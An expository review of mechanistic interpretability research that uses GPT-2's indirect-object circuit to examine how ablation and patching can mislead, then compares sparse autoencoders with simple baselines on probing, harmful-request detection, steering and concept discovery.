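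## Finding the indirect object in GPT-2: how an intervention can mislead

In the indirect object task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of sparse features in the same model. They can compare an intervention with a fairly detailed account of the computation, and have found several ways that interventions can mislead.

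### How GPT-2 picks the name

Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head contributes along chosen paths and leaves its other contributions alone. This led them to 26 of the 144 heads. The main ones carry out three steps:

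1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and add its earlier position to the residual stream.
2. At the end of the prompt, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) copy this information there, which makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The second step passes on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

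If this account is right, GPT-2 should make more mistakes when Mary is mentioned a second time. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 ranked the subject above the indirect object 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

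### Heads that take over after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the unmodified model, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers, while others attended to both names or mainly to the subject. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they write most of the answer when the model runs normally.

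A component's direct effect can differ from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds directly to the output, and the total effect is how much the output changes when an experimenter ablates the component and recomputes everything after it. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, and the backup heads add nothing in normal operation but 2.8 when the name movers are ablated. The name movers then have a direct effect of 3 but a total effect of only 0.2.

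Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also break later computations that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In their worked examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, partly making up for the loss.

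They also found a second reason for the gap. Some late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lower it less when the attention layers have raised it less. If an attention layer adds 3 to the logit and a later MLP subtracts 40% of whatever that layer adds, ablating the attention layer lowers the logit by only 1.8, even though no other component has taken over. A small total effect therefore doesn't prove that there is a backup, and an experimenter has to check which later layers changed their output.

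Testing a circuit by its performance doesn't solve the problem either. With everything outside the 26 heads ablated, GPT-2 kept 87% of its logit difference, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results were similar when they chose the heads at random, but by searching for the worst case they found sets of heads that gave results differing by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore still leaves out something that GPT-2 can use.

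*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of compensation in newer models. The researchers compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's vector partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This did not happen in GPT-2 or Phi. The reversal grew when the researchers scaled up the earlier layer's vector. When they removed that vector, the next layer tended to add one pointing in the same direction, most strongly in early layers.

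So compensation also occurs in the newer models, but this experiment doesn't show how much it distorts ablations there. Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of vectors, not the change in the model's answers. They also warn that removing a whole layer's contribution creates states that never occur in normal use, and that the response may come from a separate repair mechanism. Their result still gives another reason to check a latent's effect beyond the next layer, since that layer may cancel part of what the latent represents.

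### What to put in place of an activation

Zero, mean and resample ablation measure different things. Setting an activation to zero removes everything the component contributes, including any constant that later layers depend on. Setting it to its mean keeps that constant and removes only what varies between prompts. Resampling replaces the activation with its value from another prompt, which is realistic but carries the wrong information for the current prompt.

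The results can differ widely, even for a component with a single output $a = 10 + c$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The table gives the change in the measure $m$ on a prompt with $c = +1$, for two ways later layers might use $a$.

| Replacement for $a$ | Change if $m = 3(a-10)$ | Change if $m = (a-10)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −33 | +99 |
| Mean, 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 or −6, average −3 | 0 |

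Zero ablation gives very large effects in both columns because $a$ is never near zero. Mean ablation and the average over resampled values agree in the first column but not in the second. There, $m$ equals 1 on every real prompt, so the information in $c$ makes no difference to the output. Resampling correctly finds no effect, but mean ablation finds one because it sets the component's output to 10, a value the component never produces.

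Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, so they replaced activations with their averages instead. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over these sentences would still contain the information that a name occurs twice, and the ablation would leave part of the mechanism in place. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which removes the repetition and keeps the grammar.

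Resampling has problems too. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the results varied considerably from prompt to prompt, although the ablated layer's direct effect was close to zero on average. Resampling one component can also produce combinations of activations that no prompt would. For example, if an experimenter resamples one of the four heads in layers 7 and 8, that head may mark the first name as the repeated one while the other three mark the second name.

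These problems don't depend on the size of the model. A larger network still has components whose outputs are far from zero, and its later layers still respond nonlinearly to an average. Researchers have to measure how much the choice of replacement matters, for example by repeating an ablation with more than one kind. Even if the results agree, backup heads could still be compensating for the ablated component, or the ablation could have come too late in the network or left part of the concept behind, as happened with the bracket models and BERT.

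### A patch that works through an unused direction

The interventions described so far can make an important component look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can make an unimportant component look important. An example with only two dimensions is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first equals $s$, which is $+1$ on some prompts and $-1$ on others, but no later layer uses $h_1$. The second is 0 on every prompt, although later layers would respond if it changed. The output is $y = s + 2h_2$, where $s$ reaches the output by a route that bypasses this activation. On every ordinary prompt, $y = s$.

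An experimenter now takes the activation $h_A = (1, 0)$ from a prompt with $s = +1$ and patches it into a run with $s = -1$, where the activation is $h_B = (-1, 0)$. The patch applies only along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, the correct output for the other prompt, so the model seems to store $s$ along $v$. But patching $h_1$ alone leaves the output at −1 because nothing reads $h_1$, and patching $h_2$ alone does the same because $h_2$ is 0 on both prompts. Patching the whole activation doesn't change the output either. The diagonal patch works only because it adds half of the difference in $h_1$ between the prompts to $h_2$, which later layers read. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

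They expected to find such pairs in the hidden activations of MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which the next matrix maps to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

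Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the direction that best changed the output when patched. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names in "Mary and John", aiming to make GPT-2 answer "John". In the table, a 100% drop means the logit difference fell to zero, and a negative number means the patch increased the difference in favor of "Mary". For the residual stream, "read" means read by the queries of the three name movers, since other heads read the remaining directions.

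| What they patched, at the last token | Drop in logit difference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its part that the next matrix reads | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its part that the next matrix ignores | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
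| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its part that the name movers ignore | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The MLP results match the two-dimensional example. Intervening on one direction has a sizeable effect, but intervening on the whole activation has no effect in the intended direction. Removing the part of the direction that nothing reads eliminates most of the effect. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. The researchers also separately calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the residual stream direction has a cosine of 0.78 with it.

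They tested the directions on new names, objects and templates, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the problem. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which makes it hard to argue that the patch revealed something GPT-2 had learned.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, a model about twelve times as large, when they changed its completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. This may explain why a popular method of editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them. Editing an MLP's weights can activate a route the model doesn't normally use, in much the same way. The argument should apply to any transformer whose MLPs are wider than its residual stream, which is the usual design.

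### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations will usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation may include such directions.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Everyone agrees that the third entry carries $x$ to the output. Patching that entry from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then keep only the part of this direction that affects the output, which is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the patch gives only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test for illusions.

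That result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and this makes the output 5 again. But the diagonal between the first two entries, their example of an illusion, also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends on only one direction in this network, so the part that affects the output is the same for every direction with any effect. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here, and Wu and colleagues are right that it doesn't define a faithful explanation. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the next matrix's output depends on 768 directions.

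Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the percentage drop in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the drop is about 50% and the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2's probabilities for the two names are seldom this close on this task. At an average logit difference of 3.5, a drop of 46.7% reduces the odds for "Mary" from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half deserves attention.

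The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that this only shows that some patch can make the model return the other answer, which is unsurprising, and that the direction would probably not work for other facts.

Patching can't settle part of the dispute. In the two-dimensional example, we can describe the activation equally well by its values along the two diagonals, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both values vary with $s$, later layers read both, and their effects cancel exactly. Under this description, the patch changed a real representation of $s$ and stopped the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but think it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains such a cancelling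 pair, and their result with random weights supports them.

The range of the activations matters more than the label for understanding what GPT-2 does with ordinary sentences. The patch puts the MLP's output in a state it doesn't normally reach, so we learn little from it about how the model normally arrives at its answer. The two groups agree on where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction switched the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in the MLP.

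### A dictionary built from known attributes

Knowing what matters in this task also makes it possible to test sparse dictionaries against a reference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order of the two. For each value of each attribute, they computed a feature vector by averaging the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall mean $\bar h$. For example,

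$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}\big] - \bar h, \qquad \hat h = \bar h + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

Each reconstruction $\hat h$ uses three features from this supervised dictionary. Simple averages work here because the templates combine the attributes independently. If Mary always came first, the vector for her name would also encode the order of the names. The researchers recommend regression in such cases.

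They compared this dictionary with two kinds of SAE, one trained on activations from the task's own sentences and one on ordinary web text. There were three tests:

- **Approximation.** They replaced activations throughout the circuit with their reconstructions and measured the logit difference. They also removed the reconstructions, to see whether this did as much damage as mean ablation. The supervised dictionary did well, the task SAEs were clearly worse, and the general SAEs were worse again.
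- **Control.** They tried to change one attribute by swapping a few features. With the supervised dictionary, this means subtracting the vector for "Mary" and adding the vector for another name. For an SAE, an algorithm chose whichever latents brought the activation closest to that of the target prompt, so nobody had to label them. The score was how often the model then gave the same answer as after patching in the target activation itself.
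- **Interpretability.** They checked whether each latent was active on a recognisable set of prompts, such as those with a particular name in first position, and whether latents with good descriptions affected the output accordingly.

The dictionaries differed most clearly on the control test. Swapping one supervised feature gave the right answer more than 80% of the time for every attribute. With two to six changes, the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The general SAEs often needed 32 changes or more, and the edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction, which is much like replacing the activation. Results for the subject's name were less informative because the model often gave the target answer without any edit.

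Unlike some of the tests that Korznikov and colleagues examined, this one distinguished learned directions from random ones. Task SAEs with frozen random decoders controlled the model much less well than fully trained task SAEs. The SAEs with random decoders did about as well as the general SAEs, although they had the advantage of training on the task's own sentences. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow these gaps.

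Yet many latents in the general SAEs also had good descriptions, similar in kind to those in the task SAEs, so readable latents were not enough for efficient control. The descriptions were still informative, since removing the well-described latents from the task SAEs often did much of the damage that mean ablation did.

An SAE trained to reconstruct activations can miss a feature that matters, as happened with one name mover head. The head's queries contain both names, and ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found latents for individual indirect objects but few for individual subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, so learning them reduced reconstruction error more. When the researchers shrank those vectors, more latents for subjects appeared. Elsewhere, the SAEs split the order of the names,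 which has only two values, into many latents that were hard to interpret.

All of these comparisons depend on having the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from the earlier study of the circuit, tried alternatives that did no better, and confirmed by editing that the three attributes capture what the model uses. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text, or for a property such as deception, and with one, a researcher would have much less need for an unsupervised dictionary. The reference is also biased toward categories that people find natural. The control test avoids some of this bias by allowing any combination of latents, but a person still chooses which attribute to change.

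## Usefulness on practical tasks: dictionaries against simple baselines

Without a list of the attributes that matter in ordinary text, researchers often judge a dictionary by whether it helps them classify texts or steer a model better than simpler methods do. But a latent, like a probe, can be useful without having a causal role in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. It was active mainly on punctuation, and in that dataset the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The latent helps with the classification whether or not later layers use it. Conversely, if later layers depend on a latent that has the same activation on every input, ablating it ruins the output, but it can't help anyone tell one text from another.

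### Adding dictionaries to a set of classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic regression on those alone.

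They expected the SAE probes to have an advantage when the training data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns. They therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%. They also tested eight tasks on changed inputs, such as translated text.

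With so many datasets and dictionaries, some SAE probes will beat the baselines by chance. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that scored best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or imbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets, but including them did not meaningfully raise the average test score in any setting.

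Adding another probe to choose from can lower test performance because validation scores are noisy. Suppose a baseline has a true AUROC of 0.90 and an SAE probe 0.88, and each validation score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.02. The SAE probe then scores higher on validation about 24% of the time, and selecting it in those cases lowers the expected test AUROC by 0.02.

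This procedure doesn't work when the validation data have wrong labels or differ in kind from the test data. In those cases, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. In one task, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99 scored only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Removing latents that a language model rated irrelevant improved results on changed inputs in two of three tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.05.

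An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this approach and found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes used all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all tokens, by learning how to weight them. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports using 60, so the changes come from a small number of datasets.

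Other studies of Gemma have reported better results for SAE classifiers against last-token baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to the weaker baselines, because the studies also differ in their data, latent selection and classifiers.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAE probes on detecting harmful user requests, a task with an obvious safety use. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added. The out-of-distribution test set used other sources and two new jailbreaks. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

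A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 SAE latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones. The team had expected the sparse probe to do better on the shifted set because it would be less likely to rely on accidental correlations.

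A baseline of 0.999 leaves no room for improvement, so the task could only show whether another method did worse. The gap is still informative because the activations contained a linear direction for harmful intent that a small set of latents did not reproduce. Smith and colleagues cited this as one of several pieces of evidence for giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but they did not conclude that SAEs are useless.

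Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test. He argued that a sparse probe generalises well only if the label depends on a few of the model's concepts, and "harmful" as the datasets define it may depend on many. If so, the experiment tested a hypothesis about classification, not the quality of the decomposition. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary doesn't contain the right concepts. These points can both be true. The result is evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful requests, but much weaker evidence against the claim that their latents correspond to something in the model.

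### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering for the same 500 concepts. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the SAEs. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, and the test examples included words used in a different sense. For steering, a judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant response that ignores the concept scores 0.

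The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

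The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing the SAE latent that best detected the concept in the training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. This makes sense because detection uses the latent's encoder weights, while steering uses its decoder direction. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 did better at steering because its training includes the model's output as well as the concept labels.

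A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using Gemma, so high detection scores on these texts are weak evidence about the model. The jump in the SAE's detection score also suggests that many of the labels described their latents poorly, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the SAE's low scores.

Arad and colleagues showed that selecting latents by their effect on the output improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels. They matched latents with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. With these labels, steering on several sites came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small added weight matrices, but it remained below prompting. Removing their filter for effects on the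 output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the procedure.

The comparison with LoRA favors SAE steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the topics were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler topics can't explain the whole improvement, because the gap between prompting and SAE steering mostly closed on the score for expressing the concept. Their result is good evidence that bad labels made the latents look less steerable than they are, but it doesn't show that a practitioner will find a latent for an arbitrary concept.

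### Better reconstruction and better task results

Most new SAE designs aim for more accurate reconstruction with the same number of active latents. A common measure is loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction loss in normal operation, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros do. Zeros usually do enormous damage, which makes the measure lenient. If the three losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 10, the score is 97%, even though the reconstruction made the model noticeably worse.

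*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including loss recovered, readability of latents, sparse probing and removal of knowledge about biological weapons. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. A researcher choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction would have rejected the design that best separated concepts. *SAEBench* also describes an extreme case in which an unlimited dictionary could devote one latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent but explain nothing.

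Some of the eight measures are only diagnostic, and Karvonen and colleagues report that simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks. So a better rank among dictionaries doesn't show that using one is worthwhile. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released over about 14 months and found that newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

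Changing the training objective does not automatically help either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary trained to preserve what linear probes can read. On 113 classification tasks, probes restricted to five of its latents scored about 0.004 lower in AUROC than probes on an ordinary SAE with nearly the same reconstruction error and sparsity. The difference is tiny and comes from a single pair of dictionaries for Pythia-160M.

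### Why a few latents can miss a concept

A dictionary's latents contain no information that the original activation lacks, and may contain less. Smith and colleagues measured the loss by training linear probes on the reconstructions. The AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the shifted set, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss.

The missing part may be a direction that the dictionary never learned, partly because of its training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. A latent for refusing would not reduce the training loss on text that contains no refusals, however important refusing is in conversation. Smith and colleagues finetuned the dictionaries on real chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training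 new dictionaries only on chat data did about as well as finetuning. Adding the harmful requests to the finetuning data made no significant difference, so unsuitable data explain only part of the failure.

Another cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace it to the sparsity penalty. For an illustration, suppose a model represents "begins with e" along a direction $f_e$ and the word "elephant" along a perpendicular direction $f_w$, both of length 1. On "elephant", the activation is $f_e + f_w$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both of them, with a total activation of 2. It could instead learn the combined direction

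$$d = \frac{f_e + f_w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

for its "elephant" latent. One latent with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ then reconstructs the word perfectly, and the "begins with e" latent can stay silent. It still works for "eagle" and "engine", so the dictionary loses no accuracy and pays a smaller penalty.

A reader can't tell from the passages that activate the "begins with e" latent that it fails to activate on "elephant", because those passages all contain words beginning with "e". Ablation can also mislead. Removing the "begins with e" latent on "elephant" changes nothing because it is already at zero, while removing the "elephant" latent also removes information about spelling.

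Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also studied first letters in Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words beginning with "s" but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with a linear probe for the letter as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

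They prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and ablated each latent. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the probe's direction from that latent and ablated only what was left. This is good evidence that the model got the letter from the latent labelled as the word "short". They needed the probe to identify the part of the latent that represented the letter, and the ablation to show that this part affected the answer.

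Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Matryoshka SAEs do better on SAEBench's absorption measure, and researchers still use the test for new designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026). First letters are convenient to study because anyone can check which words should activate the latent. There is no similar list of texts that should activate a latent for harmful intent, so it is hard to tell how much of the DeepMind result comes from absorption and how much from missing or diffuse concepts.

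### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these negative results are about the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, a person names a concept in advance, and many methods work well on a named concept. Dictionaries have a comparative advantage in discovery, where a researcher selects latents that meet some criterion and only then finds out which concepts they represent.

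One of their two main examples uses news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Because these hypotheses are about headlines and readers, a researcher can test them without the latents by labelling the headlines for each concept and checking whether it correlates with engagement.

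The other example, from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), concerns a model's computation. Their model rhymed a line of verse ending in "grab it" with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. When the same model added 36 and 59, one latent was active for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5. These latents suggest how the model might arrive at 95, but only an intervention can show that the model uses them.

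Several other successes that Peng and colleagues cite fall in between. For example, latents computed from the outputs of two OLMo2 models showed that the larger one was better at reproducing archaic spellings in historical texts. This finding describes the models' behaviour but not the computation that produces it.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery, because a researcher checks each hypothesis afterwards. A "begins with e" latent that doesn't activate on "elephant" would still suggest the right hypothesis. But checking only rules out false hypotheses. Like screening by ablation, it can't recover what the dictionary left out, so the causes of poor detection can also make discovery incomplete.

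SAEs should also be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed, from a latent active on question marks, that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the probes they reported. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. They describe finding the flaw as a use of SAEs for studying "datasets as much as models", and point out that a dictionary for one model can reveal problems in data intended for another.

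Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found a latent for ungrammatical sentences that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences. They could also trace the full stops in the AI-written texts without an SAE, by running a logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its score was highest. A dictionary still has the advantage of splitting a classifier's evidence into parts that someone can read separately. Marks mentions a similar surprise from a model-auditing exercise, where a simple search of the training data by meaning was a strong competitor.

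*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports one result that favors a simple baseline and one that favors a dictionary. A linear probe predicted large errors in the model's estimate of a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary latent passed the study's validation criteria for that task. However, the dictionary had separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity without using labels, while principal component analysis, a standard unsupervised method, merged the two into one direction.

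## Ablation together with close reading: a biased classifier and supposed reasoning features

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Ablating a latent for the word "she" makes the classifier worse on this data, and so does ablating a latent for hospital work. The sizes of the two effects don't show which latent a profession classifier ought to use. A person can immediately see which latent is about gender and which is about work by reading the passages that activate them, but reading alone would also turn up many latents for women's names and pronouns that have no effect on the classifier.

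*Sparse Feature Circuits* combines ablation with close reading to study a biased classifier. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on the inputs that activate each latent. They learned a lot about what activates the latents but little about what the latents do.

### Finding the latents worth reading

The method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* requires trained dictionaries at many points in a model and a measure $m$ of some behaviour:

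1. Treat each latent and each dictionary's reconstruction error as a separate node.
2. Estimate each node's effect on $m$ by attribution. The simplest estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers used integrated gradients with ten points.
3. Average over the examples and keep the nodes whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. Estimate the connections between nodes in a similar way.
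4. Ablate everything outside this circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Then ablate the circuit and keep the rest, to see whether the method missed anything important.

Without the error nodes, the circuit would lose whatever the dictionaries don't represent. But nobody can interpret an error node by close reading, because it is a different vector on every input.

The researchers scored a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

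$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average of $m$ when every node outside the circuit has its mean value, $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when all nodes do, and $m(M)$ is the average for the unmodified model.

On sentences where a verb had to agree with its subject, about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. Accounting for half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison overstates the dictionaries' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The second test gives better evidence for the latents themselves, because ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the behaviour even when all the errors stayed in place.

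The circuits that the researchers annotated by hand were smaller, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma for agreement across a relative clause. Their latents had understandable roles, such as detecting whether the subject is plural and where the relative clause ends, or promoting one form of the verb. But both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means that these nodes on their own reproduced about a fifth of the model's performance.

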